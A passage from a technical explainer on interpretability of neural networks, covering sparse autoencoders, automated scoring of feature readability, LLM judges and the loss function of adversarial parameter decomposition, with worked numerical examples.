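| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description after the correction, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE because it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods are exact. But the comparison leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, and counting them would rule out a lookup table whose number of entries has more than 600 digits.

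Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active parts learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active parts learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its parts looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but the images are simple and the researchers judged the strokes by eye.

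The method requires equal reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that the method can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because changing L0 also changes the error.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Penalising L0 can reward a worse set of parts. Suppose an SAE has one direction for French text and one for questions, so both are active on a French question. A larger SAE can add a direction for French questions, equal to the sum of the other two, and keep the original directions for other French texts and other questions. This feature splitting lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction, because a French question now needs only one active direction.

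Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a split always lowers L0 but doesn't always shorten the description. The table gives both measures for two rates of French questions. At the 1% rate, the two properties are independent.

| Share of French questions | Parts in the dictionary | L0 | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | French, question | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | French question, other French, other question | 0.19 | 0.95 |
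| 8% | French, question | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | French question, other French, other question | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting shortens the description when French questions make up more than about 2.5% of texts. Scoring by description length then favours a dictionary in which no single part means "French", so anyone who wanted to remove the model's French would have to find two parts.

These bit counts treat each part as a separate message. A code that described all the parts together would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because both distinguish the same four cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the parts separately because they want people to be able to understand each one without knowing the state of the others. One dictionary's advantage over the other therefore comes from this readability requirement.

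Splitting also occurs in trained SAEs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined SAEs on indirect object identification and found that properties with only two values had split into many smaller features that had no clear interpretation.

Absorption is a related problem that arises when one concept implies another. For example, the natural dictionary for texts about animals has an "animal" part and a "bird" part, and both are active for a bird. An SAE can lower L0 by including the animal direction in the "bird" part and switching the "animal" part off for birds. The "animal" part then seems to detect all animals but misses every bird.

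| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird, each sent separately | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Bird and non-bird animal, each sent separately | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Animal, then bird only if "animal" is on | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Description length alone doesn't solve the problem, because it favours absorption when each part is encoded separately. The natural dictionary has the shorter description only with a code that uses the hierarchy, as Ayonrinde and colleagues propose.

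### Growing the dictionary

We can test for splitting without knowing the correct parts. If a method finds parts that the network really has, enlarging the dictionary should eventually stop producing new ones. SAEs don't seem to behave this way. Goodfire reports that training larger SAEs on the same model produces more and finer features without converging on one decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on their own method. They trained versions with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents, and counted a part as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number of live parts, the sparsity and the reconstruction quality all stayed about the same. But transcoders with about 32,000 latents had more live parts than those with about 4,000, and a follow-up check indicated that the larger ones were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

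The difference probably arises because narrow copies of a mechanism, like the parts of the lookup table, interfere with one another when the masks turn on several at once.

The result is good evidence that spare capacity does not cause splitting. Even the smallest version had room for 19,456 subcomponents, almost twice as many as it needed. Bushnaq and colleagues show the counts for only one language model, but say they saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed. They also report that an earlier version of the method produced something like splitting when they increased the penalty on importance rather than the size of the dictionary. They traced this to a technical fault that allowed negative masks, and the effect largely disappeared after they fixed the fault.

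A stable count also doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones, because a decomposition can merge or split the same mechanisms at every dictionary size. One subcomponent in the "princess" graph responds to female names and to some scientific text, so it may combine two functions. Six subcomponents of another matrix all respond to the first character of an emoticon, so they could be pieces of one mechanism.

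### When the penalty on active parts is too strong

If L0 is too low, an SAE can learn parts that mix several directions, even when its dictionary is the right size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial activations, which they made by adding up known directions. One experiment used five directions, with two active on average, and the first tended to appear together with each of the others. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but limited it to 1.8 active parts on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the parts for the other four directions each took on some of the first. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those four parts took on a negative amount of the first direction. In a language model, a part for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

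The SAE mixes directions because doing so reduces its error. With 50 directions, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active parts had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE's incorrect dictionary would look better than the correct one.

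A weighted score can also favor the wrong dictionary. Suppose the score is a times the error plus c times L0, and the correct dictionary has no error when it is allowed 11 active parts. Its score is 11c, compared with 2.73a + 5c for the wrong dictionary. The correct dictionary has the lower (better) score only if c is less than about 0.46a.

Too high a limit had milder effects and left many of the parts correct, whereas too low a limit affected all of them. An SAE that started with 20 active parts and gradually came down to 11 recovered the correct directions, but one that started with two and went up to 11 did not. A search should therefore begin with many active parts and gradually remove them, as Goodfire does by lowering p during training.

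Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine between pairs of them. Mixing makes directions more alike, and in the artificial data the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 of around 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify text. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

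The overlap is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, because for Gemma it barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

### What the description should describe

Two methods can both claim to minimise description length but describe different things. SAEs and transcoders give short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition of the weights used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they want a short description of the whole computation, including its nonlinear steps, and that their own measure is only a proxy for this.

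A short list of parts can interact in complicated ways. Suppose 20 parts are each either on or off. If their effects add, 20 numbers describe their combined effect. If every combination can have its own effect, the description needs 2²⁰ numbers, or about a million. L0, the number of active parts, is at most 20 in both cases, and naming the active parts takes the same number of bits, so neither measure reflects the difference.

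The edges in the graphs for "her" and the closing bracket give the strength of each influence but not the function behind it, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graphs alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have some early evidence that their subcomponents interact more simply than they might have. They also say the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

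For now, the best measure of complexity depends on how the decomposition will be used. Monitoring a model's internal states requires a short description of its activations, while editing its weights requires a short description of the weights. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs also requires the functions between the parts, which neither description includes.

### How much of the performance to explain

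We can always shorten a description by explaining less. *Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post, argues that we can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision. At one extreme, simple statistics about sequences of three or four words account for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained language model and a large Llama model, but few people would accept them as an explanation of Llama. At the other extreme, a perfect account would have to include all the noise from training.

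Requiring a decomposition to explain everything that improves the loss can demand too much detail, because networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual examples. Measuring the loss on new data excludes many of these memorised examples, but not all. For example, if fans have posted a quotation from an obscure story dozens of times, it may appear in both the training and the test data. A circuit that recalls the quotation would then improve the test loss, but a useful description might include only the fact that the model has memorised some quotations of this kind.

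Description length can't set the level of precision either, at least not by adding the bits for the explanation to the bits for its errors. The decomposed model chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so stating the next token outright takes only 15.6 bits, while naming the active subcomponents takes around 1,440. If the aim were to transmit the model's predictions in as few bits as possible, it would be best to give no explanation. The user has to choose a tolerance for errors, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, or a weight for complexity.

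*Dmitry's Koan* suggests using weaker versions of the same network as a scale, such as copies saved earlier in training. A researcher can find the copy with a given loss and repeat the experiment on it. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar scale when they report the share of training their decomposition recovers. Their figures include 11.8% when only subcomponents with an importance above zero are kept, and for comparison they cite 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE with 16 million latents. These percentages measure only how much performance survives, because a model can match an earlier copy's loss without matching its computation.

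Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest replacing fixed importances with a cut-off for each part, so that one decomposition could provide anything from a rough summary to a full account. A user could then plot description length against error for each candidate. A candidate with a shorter description at every level of error is simpler whatever precision the user needs. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much error the user can accept.

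## Rating whether people can read the variables

The number of bits needed to name the active parts doesn't depend on what those parts respond to. A part that is active on the names of cities takes as many bits as an equally common part that is active on cities, semicolons and swear words, so the readability term U(D) has to distinguish them. The most direct test would be to have people study every part, but the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has nearly 10,000 parts in use. Researchers therefore give a language model a task that it can do well only if a part follows a recognisable pattern, and compare a sample of its answers with people's.

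### Predicting activations from a label

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace the usual procedure to work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. One language model reads passages on which a part is active and writes a short label for it. (Bills and colleagues labelled neurons.) A second model sees only the label and a new passage, and predicts how strongly the part is active at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

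score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the part score about 0.

Suppose an invented part is active on the names of cities, and the second model has to make predictions from one of two labels.

| | The | train | from | Paris | reached | Lyon | Score |
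|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "capital cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.99 |

The part is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.23 comes entirely from the label. A low simulation score can therefore mean that the part is hard to read or that the first model described it badly. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the second model has to predict a number for every token, and Paulo and Belrose note that only fairly large models do this well.

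### Sorting active from silent examples

Detection is an easier task. The judge reads the label and a set of new passages, and says for each one whether the part is active anywhere in it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as the share of correct answers:

score = (1/M) · Σ 1[ ŷₘ = yₘ ]

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the part is active in passage m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the judge's answer. If the judge recognises 8 of 10 active passages and 9 of 10 silent ones, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge has to say whether the part is active on one highlighted token.

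*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used detection to test a network design that limits how many neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons and sorted 20 new passages for each. The average score was 0.866, against 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width and 0.565 for a narrower one. Detection can therefore separate networks with readable neurons from networks without them.

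A single part's score is much less certain. With 20 passages, a judge that guesses will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. In a decomposition with 10,000 meaningless parts, around 200 would score 0.75 or higher by luck.

The even split between active and silent passages also makes labels look more useful than they are. Suppose a part is active in one text out of 1,000, and a judge with the label classifies 90% of active texts and 90% of silent texts correctly, which gives a detection score of 0.9. In 100,000 ordinary texts, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 active ones but also 9,990 silent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged texts would be active. Someone who plans to use the labels to search ordinary text needs to know this percentage as well as the detection score.

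### Picking the intruder

Paulo and Belrose wanted to rate the part without also rating a label. They also question whether a readable part must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They think it is enough for a person to get a feel for the pattern and recognise new cases.

In their intruder test, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. The part is active in four of them. The fifth is the intruder, which activates other parts but not this one. For the invented city part, a set might look like this, with the active tokens in italics:

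1. the night train to *Lyon*
2. a small flat in *Oslo*
3. he peeled *an* orange
4. heavy rain over *Lima*
5. cheap flights from *Quito*

The judge should pick the third passage. With five passages, a random guess is right 20% of the time. The intruder has no active tokens, so the experimenters mark some of its tokens at random. Otherwise, the judge could identify it as the only passage without marks. The random marks may still give the intruder away if the part is usually active on several neighbouring tokens, because scattered marks would stand out whatever the passage was about.

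All four active passages come from the same tenth (or decile) of the part's activations, ranked by strength. The score is the average accuracy over the ten deciles:

score = (1/10) · Σ_d ( correct picks in decile d / trials in decile d )

Intruder and detection scores often differ. For 56 SAE latents from a language model with 135 million parameters, the correlation between them was only 0.59, although a language model judged both tests. A part with a high intruder score and a low detection score probably needs a better label, while a low intruder score suggests a problem with the part itself.

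| Score | What the judge does | Needs a label? | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | Yes | 0 |
| Detection | Sorts active passages from silent ones | Yes | 0.5 |
| Intruder | Finds the one silent passage among five | No | 0.2 |

A detection score of 0.6 is worse than an intruder score of 0.6 because the two tests have different chance levels. Rescaling each score s with chance level c as (s − c)/(1 − c) puts chance at 0 and a perfect result at 1. This turns the detection score into 0.2 and the intruder score into 0.5. U(D) can be 1 minus the average of the rescaled scores, so it rises as the parts become harder to read.

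Some researchers count the parts that pass a threshold instead of averaging. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran the intruder test on 141 SAE latents from a model that predicts protein structures, with 24 to 54 trials each. It calls a latent interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. 61 of the 141 latents passed a weaker rule, which requires only that the judge do significantly better than chance. With 24 trials, nine correct answers are enough to pass, so a latent can pass this rule even if the judge is wrong more often than right.

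### Intruder scores for pieces of weights

Bushnaq and colleagues used the intruder test to compare their subcomponents with transcoder latents. For each subcomponent, they counted a token as active based on the subcomponent's causal importance there rather than how strongly it responded. They also chose intruders with a similar share of active tokens.

The subcomponents' scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. With this cut-off, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders that were each trained to reproduce the output of a single layer. They scored better than transcoders trained end to end, which, like the decomposition, have to preserve the output of the whole network.

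One could object that the cut-off excludes the difficult examples from the rating. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that the weak importances hardly affect performance. Raising the cut-off from zero to 0.1 increased the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. That is a good defence if the same cut-off applies to the rest of the score, but the average of 205 active subcomponents per position counts every importance above zero. A candidate's readability, omissions and complexity should all be scored on the same set of active parts.

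What a subcomponent seems to mean can also depend on whether people see examples chosen by importance or by response. One subcomponent in the second layer's attention module responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". It affects the output by directing attention to an earlier word, and has little effect unless another subcomponent has marked a suitable word there. Someone who saw only its strongest responses would label it "linking verbs" and miss the construction that someone who saw the important cases would notice.

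### What the automatic labels missed

The labels in the same decomposition came from an automatic method, and Bushnaq and colleagues found several that were wrong or incomplete when they examined the subcomponents themselves. Two subcomponents tend to be active on the tokens right after the first token of a text, whatever those tokens are, but their labels didn't mention this. A labelling model that focuses on word meaning could easily miss a pattern based on position.

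The label for one of the six subcomponents in the small graph for "her" also left something out. It didn't mention that the subcomponent seems to be important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, which is why the subcomponent appears in the graph. Less seriously, a third label described a subcomponent as specific to mathematical notation, although the subcomponent was sometimes slightly active on related words in the surrounding text, such as "proof" and "Newton".

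The researchers couldn't explain some parts either. One subcomponent in the bracket graph is active over short stretches of text, as if it were tracking an opening mark that hasn't been closed, but they couldn't work out which marks start and end the stretches. These examples show that a label can omit the function that makes a part relevant to a prediction. The researchers happened to come across them, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels are wrong.

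### Weak activations and common parts

Labels usually come from passages on which a part is strongly active, and these tend to be the easiest to understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that simulation scores were much lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random passages and those with the strongest activations. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives on random passages.

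The intruder test weights all ten activation deciles equally, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. For the most readable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest deciles, while for the others it dropped more steeply. Reporting accuracy by decile therefore shows whether a label fits a part in general or only when the part is strongly active.

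Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the same latent but one comes from a different activation decile. The judge found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones around 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. If latents were just on or off and each had one meaning, the judge would have had to guess in both cases. A single label like "cities" may therefore hide a difference between what a part responds to strongly and weakly.

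Averaging over parts creates a similar problem. Suppose a decomposition has 990 parts that are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have a score of 0.9, and ten that are each active on half of all tokens and have a score of 0.3. The average over all parts is 0.89. But at a typical token about five common parts and one rare part are active, so the average over active parts is only 0.40. This lower average is more relevant to someone trying to explain a particular output. Common parts can be particularly hard to read in practice. In the protein model, almost none of the latents in one high-frequency group had a clear meaning.

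### Readable parts in random networks

A network that has learned nothing can have readable parts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar readability and reconstruction scores.

This is less strange than it sounds. An SAE can turn the word information that a random network passes along into a part that is active only on "Tuesday", and any judge will find the part easy to read. The judge isn't making a mistake, since the part really does follow a simple pattern. The mistake would be to conclude that training put it there. (IIA can also be high on untrained networks, but there a powerful alignment map does the work.)

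Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with the score from a randomised network and measuring how abstract the parts are. The comparison alone can't show abstractness. A part for "Tuesday" and a part for sarcasm could have the same detection score, but only the second would suggest that the network had learned something beyond recognising words.

A readable part found in one training run may also not appear in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each that differed only in their random starting point. The average detection score was 0.72. Latents with no close match in the other SAE mostly had low or average scores, but some had high ones, so a high score doesn't show that another run would find the same part. A part without a match isn't necessarily spurious, because each SAE may have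 missed some real patterns.

### Testing labels by intervention

All three scores concern when a part is active, not what it does to the output. A label based only on active passages therefore describes the direction a subcomponent reads but not the one it writes.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used two tests to assess the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all texts that mention the labelled concept and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron carries the concept to the output, in which case changing the neuron should change the network's behaviour as though the concept had changed. Even the labels given the highest confidence had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

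The result counts strongly against those labels, but it doesn't show that labelling is wrong in principle. Single neurons often mix several concepts, so there may have been no short label that fit. Huang and colleagues question whether neurons are the right parts to describe and whether ordinary language is the right medium.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) includes a test of a label's second half that a model can judge. The judge reads a description of a feature and three sets of text. The network wrote one set while the experimenter amplified that feature, and wrote the other two while the experimenter amplified different features. The judge has to choose the set that fits the description, so chance is one in three. The score is the share of correct choices:

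score = (1/n) · Σ 1[ chosen set = set written with the feature amplified ]

Removing a part can show whether its label is specific enough. In the bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents that strongly favoured the closing angle bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.046, and other closing marks, including the round bracket, became more likely, so the model still seemed to predict a closing mark. The label "predicts closing brackets" would therefore be too broad for these two subcomponents, because they single out the angle bracket.

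Another way to test a label is to edit the model based on it. Bushnaq and colleagues took a subcomponent labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon" and changed its write vector to favour the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. If the label is right about when the subcomponent matters, the edit should change emoticons and little else. It did make "o" more likely in the right places, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix. An adjustment trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. One trained on ten examples had fewer only near the emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they chose a favourable case, so the result is evidence for this label only. Because the edit replaced what the subcomponent writes, it tested only whether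 the label is right about when the subcomponent matters.

### Model judges compared with people

An automatic score is useful only if people would find the same parts readable. Paulo and Belrose did the intruder test themselves on 56 latents, and their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model usually scored lower than they did, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. The choice of judge matters, though, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with the people was 0.64.

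These people were the researchers who designed the test, so a user without their experience might find the same latents harder to read. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with three to five trials each, the correlation between two human judges was 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other.

Model judges also did broadly well in other comparisons where the task has a correct answer. For the test with three sets of text, three graduate students judged 100 features, and the model judge was comparable to each of them under a statistical test that allowed it a margin of 0.15. *RouterInterp* (2026) had two people and a language model label the same examples, and found that the model agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But the study was small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate one.

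In a more direct test, *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave people a feature's label and two texts with similar meanings, and asked which text was more likely to activate the feature. With labels from the best method, people got an average of 43.67 out of 50 right, where guessing would give 25. The test is demanding because a vague label doesn't help people choose between similar texts. Human tests like this are especially valuable when a label writer has been trained against a model judge.

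Agreement is weaker when judges have to give an opinion. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used model judges to rate explanations of circuits, including how sound the plans for validating them were. It measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

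Kappa was 0.48 for the validation plans. If chance agreement were 50%, the judges would have agreed 74% of the time. People also agreed less with one another about the plans, so the paper doesn't use this rating in its official results.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found larger problems with model judges on another type of explanation, which includes lists of the inputs that most influenced a prediction. The models differed significantly from people in how complete, useful and satisfying they rated the explanations. This doesn't contradict the intruder results, because picking out an intruder is a different task from rating an explanation. It is a reason to base U(D) on tests with correct answers rather than on a model's ratings of how readable each part is from 1 to 10.

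### Why readable parts may not make a readable whole

A network can remain hard to understand even when every part of its decomposition scores well, partly because errors accumulate. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 53% for a six-part graph and about one in seven million for a 150-part graph. Bushnaq and colleagues could explain the six-part graph for "her" simply, but they didn't try to understand all of the more faithful 150-part graph.

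Labels for single parts also leave out how the parts work together. The subcomponent for linking verbs interacts with another that responds to "it". Together they look like a detector for phrases such as "it is", but they also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Neither label would reveal this, because the mistake lies in how the two parts combine.

A more demanding test replaces the network's real activations with predictions made from the labels. At each step, a person or a language model reads the labels and predicts how active every part should be. If the labels contain what a reader needs to know, the network should perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in 2025 and reported mostly negative results. The test measures the readability of the whole decomposition, which an average over separate parts can't do, but it requires a prediction for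 every part at every token, so it is as laborious as simulation scoring.

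## Combining the tests into one loss function

Gradient descent minimizes a single number, so using it to search for a good decomposition requires combining the separate tests into one loss. The most developed attempt is parameter decomposition, the family of methods that produced the subcomponents of the small language model. These methods start with a list of properties that a network's real mechanisms should have, and search for parts that have them. Unlike IIA, they don't start with a hypothesis such as "the network adds the first two numbers", so they have no predicted answers to compare with the network's.

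### Four properties of a good set of parts

Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four properties:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the network's output.
- Each part is simple.

Each property is easy to achieve at the expense of the others. Treating the whole network as one part satisfies the first and third properties. Treating every weight as a separate part satisfies the first and fourth, but nearly every input would need a huge number of parts. The lookup table with one invented part per input satisfies the first two but fails the third.

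In the general formula L(D), the third property covers causal error and omissions, and the second and fourth cover complexity. The first ties the parts to the network's actual weights. None of the four properties concerns readability.

### From attributions to adversaries

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each of its parts was a full copy of the network's weights, with most entries pushed towards zero. For every input, the method estimated how much each part mattered, kept the k parts with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the output. A further penalty pushed each part towards low rank.

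Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three problems with this method. First, it needs a lot of memory. Using it to split the small language model into 38,912 parts would require storing about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with about 121 million for the same number of rank-one subcomponents. Second, the researcher has to choose k in advance, and the method found the right parts only for a very narrow range of settings. Third, it estimated importance with gradient attributions, which use the effect of a tiny change to a part to estimate the effect of removing it. The two effects can differ greatly. If an attention module already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to the part responsible has almost no effect, even if removing the part would redirect the attention completely.

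The stochastic method addresses all three problems. It uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. It replaces k with a learned causal importance for each subcomponent on each input, so the number of active parts can vary. It tests these importances by turning the supposedly unimportant subcomponents down by random amounts and checking whether the output stays the same. It also removed a bias in the learned weights, which were about 10% too small in two of the test networks.

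The stochastic method worked on small artificial networks but showed faults in language models. Random masks rarely included the worst combinations, so an adversary could still ruin the output by choosing them. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds that adversary to the training loss.

A second fault was that one subcomponent could do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the activations pointed along its read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. The 2026 method therefore penalises subcomponents that are important too often.

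To predict importance, the stochastic version gave each subcomponent its own tiny network, whose only input was how strongly that subcomponent responded. Such a network can't predict the importance of a subcomponent that matters only in combination with another, like the one for linking verbs that needs a nearby "it" or "there". The adversarial version instead uses one large network that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices. The adversarial version also masks the remainder Δ along with the subcomponents.

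### The five terms

The 2026 loss is

L = β₁·L_adv + β₂·L_rand + β₃·L_imp + β₄·L_freq + β₅·L_Δ

where

L_adv = max over r of (1/B) · Σ_b KL( N(x_b) ‖ N_m(x_b) )

L_rand = average over random r of (1/B) · Σ_b KL( N(x_b) ‖ N_m(x_b) )

L_imp = (1/BT) · Σ_c s_c

L_freq = (1/BT) · Σ_c s_c · log₂(1 + s_c)

L_Δ = (1/P) · Σ Δᵢⱼ²

B is the number of passages in a batch, T the number of tokens in each, and P the number of weights that the method decomposes. As before, N is the original network, N_m is the network with masks m = g + (1 − g)·r, and g is a subcomponent's causal importance. The quantity s_c is the total importance of subcomponent c over the batch, with each importance raised to the power p:

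s_c = Σ_b Σ_t |g_btc|ᵖ

The first two terms test whether the needed parts are sufficient, L_imp keeps their number down, and L_Δ keeps the remainder small.

L_freq is the least obvious term. In a batch of 32,768 positions, a subcomponent that is important on half of them contributes 0.5 × log₂(16,385), or 7.0. If it does two separate jobs, each on a quarter of the positions, the method can replace it with two subcomponents that contribute 0.25 × log₂(8,193) each, or 6.5 together. L_imp is 0.5 either way, so only L_freq favors separating the jobs.

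Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form mainly by trial and error, but they also argue that an error in a subcomponent's stored numbers does damage every time the subcomponent is important, so one that is important more often has to be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it is important.

### One training step

For the language model, each step of training goes as follows.

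1. Draw 64 passages of 512 tokens and run the original network on them. Record its outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Feed those activations to the importance network, which gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every position.
3. At each position, choose a random number of the 24 matrices. Mask their subcomponents and remainders with uniformly random r, leave the other matrices as they were, and run the network. The KL divergence from the recorded outputs is L_rand.
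4. Start from the adversary's values of r at the end of the previous step, and adjust them twice by gradient ascent to increase the divergence, keeping them between 0 and 1. Then run the network with the resulting masks, again on a random choice of matrices. The divergence is L_adv, and its gradient also gives the adversary a third update.
5. Calculate L_imp, L_freq and L_Δ, and add the five terms with their weights.
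6. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total. The original network's weights never change.

Reusing the adversary's values saves computation, because the adversary doesn't have to restart its search for every batch. It also keeps the adversary from fitting r to particular passages, since the passages change at every step. However, training could shape the subcomponents so that this one adversary gets stuck in a poor solution. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the result with a new adversary on each batch. L_adv was 0.57 with the reused adversary at the end of training and 0.93 with new adversaries on evaluation data.

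The importance network is an eight-layer transformer with, by a rough count, 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. None of the five loss terms penalizes its size. A network that large could learn to pick a convenient set of parts for each input, much as a powerful alignment map can make a false explanation fit. The random and adversarial masks limit this, because the importance network can keep a part from being turned down but can't force any part off.

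### The loss on a two-by-two matrix

To see how the terms work together, suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and receives only the inputs [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Its outputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The calculation uses squared distance instead of KL divergence because the outputs aren't probabilities.

One candidate splits W by input. Its first part reads x₁ and writes (1, 1), and its second reads x₂ and writes (1, −1). Each input needs only one part, and turning down the other has no effect because it reads a zero.

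Another candidate splits W by output. Its first part computes x₁ + x₂ for the first output, and its second computes x₁ − x₂ for the second output. Each input needs both parts. If the candidate still marks the second part as unimportant, the masks can scale the second output by any r from 0 to 1, which gives an error of (1 − r)². This error averages 1/3 over random r, and the adversarial choice of r = 0 raises it to 1.

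The table adds two more candidates, one that keeps only the part for x₁ and one with no parts. Everything they leave out goes into Δ. The weights in the total are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.

| Candidate | L_adv | L_rand | L_imp | L_freq | L_Δ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Split by output | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.17 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Split by output, second part marked unimportant | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.03 |
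| Only the part for x₁ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| No parts | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 |

The split by input is at least as good as either split by output on every term, so it beats both whatever the weights are. Its lead over the last two candidates depends on the weights. If the weights on L_imp and L_freq were eight times larger, its total would be 2.40, and the best decomposition would be the one with no parts.

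The best importances aren't exactly 1 either. Suppose the split by input gives each needed part an importance of g. Without the frequency term, the loss is

(4/3)·(1 − g)² + 0.2·gᵖ

With p = 2, the loss is lowest at g = 0.87, because slightly understating the importance reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. With p = 0.4, the loss is lowest near g = 0.97, so lowering p during training also brings the importances of needed parts closer to 1.

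### Results on the language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition for 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, while the language model itself was trained on 52 billion. Given the size of the importance network, decomposing the model still probably took more computation than training it.

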